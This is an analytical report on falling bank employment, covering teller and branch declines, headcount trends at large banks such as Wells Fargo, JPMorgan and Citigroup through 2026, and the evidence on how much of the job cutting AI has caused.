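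Popular accounts sometimes report a much steeper fall because they compare all tellers in an earlier year with only full-time tellers in a later one. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's data site, shows 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. The bureau counted 560,000 tellers of all kinds in 2010. Comparing 560,000 with 164,000 gives a fall of 71%, but the number of all tellers fell by 39% between 2010 and 2023. Part-time work explains some of the gap between the two counts for 2010, since about 27% of tellers worked part-time. The full-time series also comes from a survey of households instead of employers.

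Mobile banking cannot explain all of the decline in teller jobs. About 64,000 of these jobs disappeared between 2007 and 2011, during and just after the financial crisis. *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) cites an FDIC survey showing that, as late as 2013, only 5.5% of households did most of their banking by mobile phone. By 2023, 48% did. Over those ten years, the share relying mainly on tellers fell from 33% to 15%, and the share relying mainly on cash machines fell from 24% to 14%. Teller jobs fell by about 13,000 a year between 2011 and 2020, then by about 28,000 a year until 2023, as the pandemic pushed more customers online. The number of teller jobs has barely changed since.

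Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, explains in the commentary *Vanguard Chief Economist* that phones did what cash machines had not because mobile banking removed the need to visit the bank. A cash machine automated only one of the tasks in a visit. New laws also helped, including one in 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping customers to deposit cheques from their phones.

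Banks needed fewer branches because customers made fewer visits. Adams and Sherlund count 94,725 branches of banks and savings institutions in 2014 and 76,742 in 2024, a fall of 19%. The average distance from a household to its nearest branch rose by at most 0.28 miles, even in the least densely populated areas. In research that Adams and Sherlund cite, the median urban branch that closed between 2013 and 2018 was 0.18 miles from one that stayed open. Banks had opened branches close together to compete for customers, so they could close many without leaving an area.

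Closures account for a little less than half of the lost teller jobs. Tellers also work in credit unions, which had about 20,000 branches throughout the decade to 2024. If credit unions had as many in 2010, when bank branches were near their peak of 99,500, the total number of branches has since fallen by 19%. Tellers per branch fell by 25%, from 4.7 to 3.5. Bessen's calculation now gives a fall in teller jobs: 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.61, or 39% fewer tellers.

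The branches that banks chose to close suggest why they closed them. A branch is worth more to a bank if its depositors put up with low interest rates. Narayanan and colleagues estimated this value for each branch by using local people's age, income, education and shareholdings to predict how readily they would respond to better rates elsewhere. They then compared branches of the same bank in the same year, so differences between banks in strategy or technology spending could not explain the results.

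Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that in recent years banks closed about 5% of their branches a year in areas where customers were most sensitive to interest rates, and less than 2% in less sensitive areas. Customers who look for better rates also tend to be comfortable with mobile banking, and location data from their phones show that they visit branches less. Branches in these areas earn less from deposits, and customers have less use for them. Growth in local mortgages and small-business loans was a poor predictor of closures.

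This is good evidence about which branches closed, but it is less conclusive about why. Education and income predict both rate-shopping and phone banking, so the study can't fully separate closures caused by low profits on deposits from those caused by few branch visits. When Narayanan and colleagues added data on visits, the effect of deposit value weakened only slightly. They also cite research finding that competition from non-bank lenders contributed to closures between 2011 and 2017, so lending may have mattered more early in the decline.

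Evidence from other countries supports the view that technology contributed to branch closures. Mobile payments spread faster in many of them than in the US, and branches per person fell twice as fast in the EU as in the US. The Netherlands lost 85% of its branches.

Official forecasters failed to predict the fall in teller jobs, then underestimated it. In 2012 the bureau expected the number of tellers to grow by 1%, to 567,300, by 2020. Thirty years of cash machines had given it little reason to expect a fall, but the actual number in 2020 was a quarter lower than forecast. The bureau later projected a loss of 41,800 jobs between 2016 and 2026, which implied about 462,000 tellers at the end of the period. By 2025 there were already more than 120,000 fewer than that. The bureau now expects another 44,700 jobs to go by 2035, but its record is a reason to treat that number with caution.

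### How much growth it takes to keep the jobs

If a branch needs 13 people instead of 20, the number of branches has to rise by 54% to keep the same number of people employed (20 ÷ 13 = 1.54).

| Case | Staff needed | Growth needed to keep all jobs | Actual growth | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabot, deposits, 1988–1998 | 67 → 53 per million cheques | 26% | 180% | +121% |
| Cabot, exceptions, 1994–1996 | 650 → 470 per 65,000 exceptions | 38% | None (fixed workload) | −28% |
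| US urban branches, 1988–2004 | 20 → 13 per branch | 54% | 43% | −7% |
| Tellers in all US branches, 2010–2025 | 4.7 → 3.5 per branch | 34% | −19% | −39% |

Jobs can survive automation if lower prices attract enough extra demand. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, gives weaving as an example. Machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it.

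Banking offers less evidence than the cash-machine story suggests that cheaper service brings in enough new work to preserve jobs. Cabot's deposit department grew because the bank bought its rivals, and urban branches multiplied partly because the law changed, so neither shows that cheaper service was enough by itself. For some tasks, better service does not increase demand. Customers do not want more overdrafts because their bank has become better at processing them, so a more productive exceptions department is likely to shrink unless the bank gains customers. Cabot's exceptions department started growing again after another acquisition.

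For extra demand to create jobs, serving it must also require more staff. In the 1990s every new branch needed people to take in cash, check identities and open accounts. Phones later let banks serve more customers without adding branch staff. The share of US households without a bank account fell from 8.2% in 2011 to 4.2% in 2023, even as banks cut tellers. In 2023, 68% of households still used a teller at least some of the time. But video kiosks let a teller in one place serve customers in several branches, and the bureau expects these kiosks to reduce the number of tellers further.

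Schickling argued in August 2026 that AI was still closer to the cash machine than to the phone, because it was automating tasks while leaving the organisation of work largely unchanged. That is little reassurance for bank staff. Cash machines were in use for about 40 years before teller numbers fell, but more than a third of teller jobs disappeared in little over a decade once customers had another way to bank.

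### The work that customers took over

Some of what looks like automation in banks is work that customers now do themselves. Bessen distinguishes automation, which reduces the labour needed for a task, from self-service, which changes who does the task and may even increase the total labour. An airline kiosk, for example, moves work from the ticket agent to the traveller.

Cash machines and phones automate some of the teller's work and shift some of it to the customer. At a cash machine, the customer identifies herself with a card and code, enters the amount and counts the notes, while the machine pays out the cash and records the withdrawal. With a phone she can also pay bills and move money between accounts, but no clerk is there to notice if she types the wrong account number.

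Customers who deposit a cheque by phone do work that the bank used to do. They turn the cheque the right way up, photograph both sides and usually type in the amount. At Cabot in 1998, preparers, a camera and keyers did these tasks. Software still reads the image and checks the deposit, but the bank no longer has to pay anyone to prepare the cheque.

Customers usually gain, because a few minutes on a phone replace a trip to the branch and a wait in line. The bank's accounts don't include the customer's unpaid time or the saved trip; they show only a smaller payroll and higher revenue per employee. Customers who cannot or do not want to use a phone gain less and may have to travel farther. One measure of this group, the share of households that banked only through tellers, fell from 17.5% in 2013 to 3.6% in 2023.

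## Where bank headcount has fallen and risen since 2021

The number of bank tellers in the US has barely changed since 2023, yet some of the country's largest banks have lost thousands of staff since then, so most of the recent losses are probably in other kinds of work. News reports often confuse falls in headcount with cuts that a bank has announced but not made and with hours that AI has supposedly saved, neither of which means that the bank employs fewer people.

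Even then, the headcount figure does not show how many people the bank dismissed. If 5,000 people leave in a year and the bank hires 2,000, its headcount falls by 3,000, even if all 5,000 retired or found better jobs.

### The world's largest banks

The 25 large banks that TABInsights studied employed more people in total in 2025 than in 2021. The change in headcount differed considerably between individual banks, such as DBS and HSBC.

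| Employees | 2011 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 large banks | 4.33 million | 4.22 million | 4.36 million | 4.35 million |
| DBS | 17,652 | 32,833 | 41,354 | 39,721 |
| HSBC | 288,316 | – | – | 208,720 |

Sixteen of the 25 banks had more staff in 2025 than in 2021. Large cuts were more common in the previous decade, before businesses used generative AI. Between 2011 and 2021, headcount fell at 13 of the banks, by a median of 14,800 people.

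TABInsights suggests that the 2025 fall in headcount, the first since 2021, may be a turning point. The fall was only about 10,000 people, or 0.2%, and because the totals are rounded to the nearest 10,000, the real change could be anything from almost nothing to almost 20,000.

HSBC had the largest fall of the 25 banks, losing nearly 80,000 staff in 14 years. Some of them kept their jobs under a new owner, because HSBC sold whole businesses, including its banks in Brazil and Canada. DBS more than doubled its staff over the same period, partly by buying other banks' businesses. When it took over Citigroup's consumer bank in Taiwan in 2023, the employees who transferred counted as a loss at Citigroup and a gain at DBS. Such deals affect a total for many banks less than they affect the figures for any one bank.

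The FDIC's count of staff at US banks fell 0.2% in 2025, or by about 4,000 people. Wells Fargo alone lost 7,600 in the second half of that year, so other US banks taken together were probably still adding staff. The comparison is inexact because Wells Fargo's figure covers the whole group, while the FDIC's covers only insured banks.

### The largest US banks, quarter by quarter

Headcount at three of the six largest US banks has moved in different directions since 2021. The figures below come from JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), Wells Fargo's *2Q26 Quarterly Supplement* (2026) and Citigroup (2026), which rounds its count to the nearest thousand.

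| End of | JPMorgan Chase | Wells Fargo | Citigroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 317,160 | 212,804 | 230,000 | 760,000 |
| September 2025 | 318,153 | 210,821 | 227,000 | 756,000 |
| December 2025 | 318,512 | 205,198 | 226,000 | 750,000 |
| March 2026 | 320,079 | 200,999 | 224,000 | 745,000 |
| June 2026 | 320,560 | 197,466 | 219,000 | 737,000 |
| **Change over the year** | **+1.1%** | **−7.2%** | **−5%** | **−3%** |

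Headcount rose in every quarter at JPMorgan and fell in every quarter at Wells Fargo and Citigroup. Wells Fargo accounts for about two-thirds of the net fall, even though its loans and deposits both grew by 12% over the year.

Wells Fargo's headcount began falling long before the current AI tools. The bank had 275,000 employees when Charlie Scharf became chief executive in 2019, according to The Next Web's *Wall Street’s six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs and posted $47 billion* (2026). By June 2026 its headcount had fallen 28%. The decline has sped up, from an average of about 10,000 people a year between 2019 and late 2025 to more than 15,000 in the year to June 2026.

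Large US banks cut more than 10,000 jobs in the second quarter of 2026, the biggest quarterly fall in at least six years, according to Bloomberg's tally in Gestión's *Se registra mayor recorte de personal bancario en años* (2026). A Chinese report on the same figures, 金融界's *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”!美国大型银行裁员速度创六年新高 AI成关键推手* (2026), attributes the fall to Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Wells Fargo and Citigroup account for about 8,500 of the lost jobs, so the other three together lost at least 1,500 or so.

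The timing of Goldman's cuts may have made the second quarter of 2026 look worse. Goldman moved its annual staff cuts to that quarter and aimed to remove 3% to 5% of its workforce, according to The Next Web. That would be 1,300 to 2,200 people at its 2021 headcount of 43,900.

Seasonal hiring also affects the figures. 金融界 reports that total headcount at the six large banks had fallen for three quarters in a row by June 2026. The three banks in the table had already lost about 4,000 people between June and September 2025. If the total for all six did not fall in that quarter, the other three must have added at least as many, which may be because new graduates often start work in the summer. Comparing June with June avoids this seasonal effect.

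The Next Web also reported that the six largest banks shed 15,000 employees in the first quarter of 2026. This is almost certainly wrong. JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Citigroup lost a net 4,600 people in that quarter, so Bank of America, Goldman and Morgan Stanley would have had to lose more than 10,000 combined. Bank of America's headcount fell by less than 1%, or about 2,000 people, over the year to June. Bloomberg also reported a record fall in the second quarter, which would have had to exceed 15,000 if The Next Web's figure were right.

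The 15,000 figure may cover a longer period. The three banks in the table lost 14,900 people between June 2025 and March 2026. Citigroup's headcount alone fell by about 5,000 in the year to March 2026, from a reported 229,000. If The Next Web used a yearly change by mistake, its article makes the first-quarter decline look several times larger than it was.

### Which jobs shrank and which grew

Although JPMorgan's total headcount was nearly flat, operations roles fell by 4% and support roles by 2%, while roles that deal with clients or bring in revenue grew by 4%, according to The Next Web. The bank's results for the second quarter of 2026 support the last figure, since the bank attributes part of its rise in costs to more "front office" (client-facing) employees and larger teams of private-banking advisers.

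The percentages also give a rough idea of how many jobs changed. Suppose that every employee belongs to one of the three groups and that total headcount stayed the same. If *c*, *o* and *s* are the shares of staff in client-facing, operations and support roles, then:

*4c = 4o + 2s, where c + o + s = 1*

This holds only if *c* is between a third and a half. JPMorgan has about 318,000 employees, so it would have added 4,000 to 6,000 client-facing roles and lost the same number of other roles. That is a small part of the workforce, but it is more than the bank's headcount growth of 3,400 in the year to June 2026.

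Dimon's much larger figure, a fall of 30% to 40% in some "discrete areas" of the bank, can be consistent with the 4% fall in operations. If all those areas were in operations and the rest of operations did not change, they could make up at most 10% to 13% of operations, because a larger share would have made the overall fall bigger. They could make up more if other operations units were growing. Dimon spoke several months after the bank gave its figures for each function, so some of the cuts may also have come later.

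The change in job numbers does not measure how many people moved between functions. If a payments clerk leaves and the bank hires an adviser from a rival, operations shrinks and the client-facing side grows, but nobody has been redeployed. The Next Web presents the shift as the "huge redeployment" that Dimon described, but Dimon was describing plans, and he added that the bank needed to "up that a little bit", according to the transcript of JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026).

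JPMorgan Chase fills thousands of roles each year, a large share of them through internal moves, according to its *Line of Business CEO Letters to Shareholders 2025*. The letters also state that "the goal is not fewer headcount", although some jobs will probably end up with fewer people.

Other banks are mostly cutting the same kinds of work. Citigroup's Jane Fraser told staff in January 2026 that AI and automation would let the bank employ fewer people in operations and in the middle office, which checks and controls the business that client-facing staff bring in. TABInsights reports that banks have slowed hiring of junior analysts and of staff for administration, credit processing and transaction processing. It expects them to hire more people to test AI models, audit AI systems and oversee outside AI suppliers, but says few such jobs exist yet.

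The evidence is less clear for software developers. Scharf says Wells Fargo has not cut coders, although AI has made its engineering teams 30% to 35% more efficient. Barclays expects to need fewer developers.

Bank of America says its AI assistant, Erica, saves work equivalent to 11,000 full-time positions and that AI coding tools save another 2,000, according to The Next Web. Together that is about 6% of its 213,000 employees, but its headcount fell by less than 1% in the year to June 2026. Most of the 13,000 "positions" are therefore hours of work that the bank says it no longer needs or would otherwise have had to pay for, rather than job cuts. Some of those hours may represent calls that customers would never have made if they had needed to wait for a person.

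### Cuts that banks have announced

Several banks have announced or are reportedly considering further cuts, but many of these jobs still exist.

| Bank | Jobs | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | About 20,000 | By the end of 2026 | Probably complete, judging by net headcount |
| Standard Chartered | 7,000 to 8,000 in corporate functions | By 2030 | Announced in May 2026 |
| HSBC | About 20,000 | Over three to five years | Reportedly under consideration |
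| Barclays | About 5,000 | Costs begin in late 2026 | Announced in October 2026 |

Citigroup's plan overlaps with the falls in headcount described above, so adding the two would count the same jobs twice. The Next Web reports that Citigroup's headcount will drop by about 60,000, to around 180,000, once the cuts are complete and Banamex, its Mexican retail bank, is a separate company. That implies Citigroup started with about 240,000 employees, including about 40,000 at Banamex. By June 2026, Citigroup had 219,000. If it separated from Banamex now and made no other cuts, it would have about 179,000.

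Two-thirds of the 60,000 jobs would therefore still exist, but at a different company. Citigroup also seems likely to cut more. After banks' third-quarter results in 2026, Sarah Butcher of the finance jobs site eFinancialCareers reported in *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* that Citigroup had moved $500 million of investment and severance spending forward to the second half of the year and still had about half of it to spend.

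At Barclays, 60% of the 5,000 job cuts will be in support functions. The bank expects to spend around $400 million on the programme in the last quarter of 2026, or up to $80,000 for each job cut. Butcher also lists cost targets at UBS, HSBC and BNP Paribas, but these cannot be converted into a number of jobs because a bank can also save money by renting less office space or paying suppliers less.

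HSBC's reported plan to cut 20,000 jobs over three to five years would mean losing 4,000 to 6,700 a year, which is close to its recent pace. The bank has lost an average of 5,700 jobs a year since 2011, including those in businesses it sold.

TABInsights estimates that 25 large banks could lose 400,000 to 520,000 jobs by 2030 if they all made cuts similar to Standard Chartered's. The upper figure is 12% of the banks' 4.35 million jobs, because TABInsights takes Standard Chartered's 8,000 cuts to be 12% of its workforce. That implies a workforce of about 67,000, but Winters put it at about 100,000 in November 2026, which would make the cuts 8%. An 8% cut across all 25 banks would be about 350,000 jobs, fewer than TABInsights' lower figure. Neither estimate allows for new jobs that might offset the cuts.

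A list of announced cuts can miss some of the largest falls in headcount. Wells Fargo, the fastest-shrinking bank in the figures above, has relied less on a single large announcement, yet it lost more people in the year to June 2026 than Standard Chartered and Barclays together plan to cut. Its finance chief, Michael Santomassimo, told analysts in July that the bank expected its headcount to fall further, according to 金融界, but the article includes no target.

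### Work that moves outside the headcount

Headcount usually excludes contractors, so it can miss both job cuts and work that has moved elsewhere. For example, the 10% cut DBS announced in 2025 targeted contract and temporary staff.

Wells Fargo is a useful test for a shift to contractors because it has lost so many employees. In the second quarter of 2025, it spent about $41,000 per employee on pay and benefits. At that rate, the 15,338 jobs it lost over the following year would have cost about $630 million a quarter. Yet its quarterly spending on professional and outside services, which should include contractors and consultants, rose by only $20 million, or 2%.

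In the hypothetical bank described earlier, the contractor received five-sixths of what the bank saved on pay. If Wells Fargo had done the same, its bill for outside services would have risen by more than $500 million a quarter. Even if the people who left earned half the average, the bill would have risen by about $260 million a quarter. A fall in other fees, such as legal bills, could hide some new outsourcing, but only a very large fall could hide that much. Wells Fargo therefore probably did not replace most of these employees with contractors.

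JPMorgan's spending on outside services rose by 28% in a year, from $3.0 billion to $3.9 billion a quarter, while pay and benefits rose by 11%. Much of the increase in outside services may have nothing to do with contract labour. The bank attributes its higher costs partly to the fees it pays other firms for distributing its investment products and to brokerage expenses, which rise when it trades more. Its trading revenue rose by 35% over the same period. Both expenses probably belong in the outside-services line, since the bank explains the increases in pay, marketing, technology and premises separately.

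Some of the $849 million increase could still be spending on contractors. If a fifth of it paid for contract workers at $30,000 each per quarter, that would cover about 5,700 people, more than JPMorgan added to its headcount that year. The accounts do not separate contract labour from brokerage, so it is unclear whether this happened.

Banks also move work to offices they own in lower-wage countries, often India. Staff at these offices, known as captive centres, are employees of the banking group, so when a job moves from Ohio to Bengaluru, workers in Ohio lose it but the group's worldwide headcount doesn't change. Total headcount at JPMorgan and the 25 large banks could therefore have stayed stable even if they moved many jobs offshore.

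Average pay is little help in detecting offshoring. A large shift to cheaper countries should lower pay per employee, but pay per employee rose by 9% at JPMorgan and 10% at Wells Fargo between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Higher bonuses or the loss of low-paid staff can raise the average, and a moderate amount of offshoring would be too small to notice. If JPMorgan moved 3,200 jobs, or 1% of its total, from a place where each costs $150,000 a year to one where each costs $40,000, it would save about $88 million a quarter. That is 0.6% of its quarterly spending on pay and benefits, which rose by $1.4 billion over the year.

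Technology suppliers are receiving more money from both banks. Quarterly spending on technology, communications and equipment rose by 15% at JPMorgan and 13% at Wells Fargo, a combined increase of about $570 million. This spending covers computers and phone lines as well as software, and some of it supports jobs at the suppliers. Wells Fargo's increase was $170 million, about a quarter of what the lost jobs would have cost at average pay. Even if all of it had gone to firms that took over former employees' work, it could have paid for only part of that work at the old cost.

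## How much of the job cuts AI caused

Wells Fargo lost about 15,300 employees in the year to June 2026. Most of its staff had AI tools by then, but the tools may have had little to do with the job losses. Banks also cut jobs when they close branches, merge, sell businesses or come under pressure from shareholders to lower costs. Some are reversing earlier hiring. The 25 large banks that TABInsights studied added about 140,000 people between 2021 and 2024.

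### What a causal claim needs

AI caused a job cut only if the job would still exist without it. Nobody can observe the same bank with and without AI at the same time, so the best substitute is to compare units that adopted AI with similar units that did not.

Suppose a bank has 20 call centres and randomly picks ten to receive an AI system. Each group of ten starts with 1,000 staff. A year later, the centres with AI have 850 staff and the others have 900.

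*effect of AI = change with AI − change without AI = −150 − (−100) = −50*

The bank could announce that its AI centres had shed 150 jobs, but 100 of those would have gone anyway.

Choosing the centres by lot matters because if managers try AI first in centres they already planned to shrink, the comparison will exaggerate its effect on jobs. The comparison will also exaggerate the effect if the AI centres send spare staff to the other centres, because each transfer counts as both a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

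Comparing whole banks is harder still, because those that buy a lot of AI differ from those that don't. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reported that the companies deploying the most AI are generally also hiring more people. A growing company can afford more of both, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Neither Wells Fargo nor Citigroup has published a comparison between units that use AI and similar units that don't, so for these two banks we have to rely on the timing of the job cuts and on what their executives say.

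### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's headcount has fallen for 24 quarters in a row, from about 276,000 in mid-2020 to 197,000 in June 2026, according to StatementDog's *富國銀行 (WFC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the bank's July call with analysts. Ten of those falls came before 2023, when few businesses were using generative AI.

In December 2025, Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said the bank had not yet reduced headcount because of AI, according to AI News' *Wall Street’s AI gains are here* (2025). By the end of that month, the bank had shed 71,000 of the 79,000 jobs it lost over six years. If Scharf was right, AI can explain at most the remaining 8,000, about a tenth of the decline.

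Scharf has given other reasons for the job cuts. At an investor conference in mid-2026, he said the bank "wasn't good at expense discipline for a long period of time", ESG Dive reported. It had several call-centre platforms and several testing functions, and it had sold some businesses. It had also spent more than $2.5 billion a year on repairs that regulators demanded after a 2016 scandal over fake accounts. Branch closures explain little of the recent fall in jobs. Wells Fargo had 56 fewer branches in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to its *2Q26 Financial Results* (2026). Even at 13 people per branch, those closures would account for only about 730 jobs.

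AI may have contributed to the recent acceleration in job losses. In the five years to June 2025, the bank lost an average of about 12,700 people a year, or 5.1% of its staff. In the following year it lost 15,300, or 7.2%. At the earlier pace, it would have lost 10,800 people that year if we project the percentage, or 12,700 if we project the number. The actual loss was therefore 2,600 to 4,500 higher than the earlier trend.

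AI's effect could be smaller or larger than those extra losses. In June 2025 regulators lifted a cap on the bank's size that they had imposed after the scandal, and the bank may since have needed fewer people for the repair work. On the other hand, the bank has been removing duplicate departments for five years and should eventually run out of them. If the ordinary cuts were about to slow, AI could account for more than 4,500 of the losses.

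Wells Fargo expected its workforce to shrink in 2026 even before it counted any savings from AI. Biswas and Nguyen (2025), in *Wells Fargo expects more job cuts in 2026*, quoted Scharf on the bank's budget: "even pre-artificial intelligence, we do expect to have less people". He gave no figure, so we can't calculate how many of the cuts would have happened without AI.

The bank's cuts also help pay for its AI. On the July call, Scharf said savings from its efficiency programme offset new investments, including AI, advertising and the hiring of bankers and advisers. A bank that cuts staff to fund AI will have falling headcount and rising AI spending even if the AI has not yet replaced anyone.

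News coverage often presents AI as the cause of job cuts that came before it. The Stack's *Wells Fargo slashing jobs by the thousands in AI push* quoted the finance chief, Michael Santomassimo, on six years of reductions, most of which happened before the bank had much AI. In October 2026 the bank reported that headcount had fallen 8% in a year. McMurray, in *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of*, introduced that figure with the words "With automation comes a reduction in force", but quoted nobody at the bank who made that connection.

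Scharf expects AI to reduce some kinds of work, including call centres, compliance, legal work, credit memos and the pitch books that investment bankers prepare for clients, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo CEO Envisions AI Influencing Staffing Decisions*. AI will therefore probably account for a larger share of the bank's job cuts in 2026 and 2027 than in earlier years.

### Citigroup

Citigroup set its target of 20,000 job cuts in January 2024, as part of a reorganisation that its chief executive, Jane Fraser, had begun the previous September. The reorganisation reduced management layers from 13 to eight and was meant to bring the bank's returns closer to those of its rivals. Most of Citigroup's staff had no generative AI tools at work until the end of 2024, so the bank set the target before it could have learned much about what the tools would save.

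The early savings from AI were also too small to explain cuts on this scale. In December 2025 Gonzalo Luchetti, Citigroup's incoming finance chief, said that productivity in software development had improved by 9%, according to AI News. That means about 92 developers can do the work of 100. The bank had about 40,000 developers in 2023. If it had used the whole gain to cut jobs, it would have eliminated about 3,300, a sixth of its target. Luchetti also described AI tools in customer service but gave no figure for them.

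AI may still have helped Citigroup reach its target. If the bank could have cut only 15,000 jobs without worsening its service, and AI let it cut the other 5,000, then AI would have caused a quarter of the cuts, even though the plan came first. The role of cheque imaging in Cabot Bank's job cuts was unclear for a similar reason.

AI could be more important in any cuts Citigroup makes beyond the original 20,000. In January 2026, Fraser gave AI and automation as a reason for needing fewer people, whereas the reason in 2024 had been too many layers of management.

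### What employers say when asked

In spring 2026, only 3% of 206 bank executives, or about six people, said AI had led to job cuts at their firms, according to American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026). Another 28% said AI was making their firms more efficient, and 12% said it was adding to what people could do in their jobs.

A larger share of the same executives expected cuts in the future. At large national banks, 33% expected significant headcount reductions within 12 months, as did 30% at midsize and regional banks, though they may also have had causes other than AI in mind. Because the survey counted executives rather than jobs, AI could have removed many more jobs than the 3% suggests if the six executives who reported cuts worked at very large banks.

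Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or 5%.

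Part of that jump in AI's share comes from a fall in other layoffs. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the overall decline. If employers had announced as many cuts in total as in 2025, the same number of AI-attributed cuts would have made up 12% of them.

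The monthly figures vary too much to reflect companies' gradual adoption of AI. The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, the May figures from CME Group (2026), and the October and November figures from Human Resources Director.

| 2026 | Announced job cuts | Employers cited AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
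| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements can move the total number of job cuts attributed to AI, so its 17-fold rise between October and November does not reflect an equal improvement in AI's ability to replace people. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and gave AI as one of several reasons. The count includes cuts that are years away, and attributing every cut in such a plan to AI would ignore the other reasons. The total is also of little use for judging AI's effect on banks. Technology companies alone announced 178,450 cuts by November, while financial firms announced about 5,100 in March.

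New York State's WARN Act requires employers to give advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks it must also name the technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported in December 2026 that still no company had cited AI in a notice.

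No company ticked the box, which is surprising. Among bank executives, 3% told American Banker that AI had led to cuts. If each of 160 companies had a 3% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none would is 0.97¹⁶⁰, or less than 1%. The comparison is loose because the companies on the New York list come from many industries, but it suggests that the form misses some cuts in which AI played a part. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state has not made clear what counts as automation or whether employers have to answer.

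### Reasons to credit AI, and reasons to deny it

Executives who blame AI for layoffs can present them as progress, when they might otherwise have to admit that the company hired too many people or that its profits are weak. This practice, called "AI washing", makes AI's effect on jobs look larger than it is. Bradley Leimer, a consultant, told American Banker that some companies had used AI as an excuse in this way. In a June 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *"替代低价值人力资本"！华尔街AI化提速，应届毕业生与AI抢饭碗*, 赵 reported similar suspicions about banks that attribute broader cost-cutting to AI.

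Other executives have reason to play down AI's role in job cuts. They need their staff to cooperate, and reporting on a government form that AI contributed to layoffs can attract attention from politicians and lawyers. Bill Winters's apology at Standard Chartered gives chief executives another reason to avoid speaking frankly.

Employers probably cite AI too often in announcements to investors and too rarely in legal notices and messages to staff. These biases don't cancel out, because they affect different statements. They could explain why employers cite AI for a fifth of announced layoffs nationwide but for none in New York's notices.

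Scharf's denial deserves slightly more weight than most because he made it at an investor conference, where claiming that AI had already cut jobs might have impressed the audience. But Wells Fargo had less to gain from such a claim than other banks, since it could already show investors five years of falling headcount.

### Jobs that go without a layoff

Layoff counts miss jobs that a bank leaves empty. Scharf said that Wells Fargo wants to make as many of its cuts as possible through normal attrition, by not replacing people who leave. Wells Fargo's staff shrank by 7.2%. If 10% of a bank's staff leave each year, it can shrink by that much in a year by replacing only 28 of every 100 leavers, with no layoffs to report.

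Some banks are now shrinking by hiring less. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that by July 2026 banks had frozen hiring in some areas as they introduced more AI. 赵, citing Bloomberg, describes large US banks taking on fewer junior analysts. In both cases, the people who lose are applicants who would otherwise have been hired, and counts of dismissed workers don't include them.

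Slower hiring doesn't prove AI's influence either. William Demchak, the chief executive of the US bank PNC, told the December 2025 conference that the bank's headcount had stayed about the same for a decade while the business grew. He credited automation and changes to the branch network, and most of that decade came before generative AI. To measure generative AI's effect, we would need to know how many people PNC would have hired with its older software alone.

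New laws may produce better figures. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose AI's role in large layoffs, and California will do so from July 2027. Both rules apply only to layoffs, so they will miss jobs that employers leave unfilled. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI displaced, how many jobs it created and how many vacancies they chose not to fill because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The governor had not signed it as of late August. The answers would still reflect employers' own judgements and biases.

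### Savings announced too early

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant. It let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

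The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 jobs. If an employee answers 30 calls a day, that is work for about 13 people. It would be work for 45 only if each answered about nine calls a day. The estimate also depended on how many calls the bank would have received without the AI system. If calls were rising for other reasons, the system could have handled thousands of them and still left the staff as busy as before.

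The case involved fewer than one in a thousand of the bank's employees and became public because a union challenged it. A bank whose staff have no union to check the figures may make the same mistake and leave customers waiting longer without the error becoming public.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, made a much larger claim in February 2024. It said an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents, after handling two-thirds of customers' chats for a month. Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, repeatedly presented the company as an example of what AI could replace.

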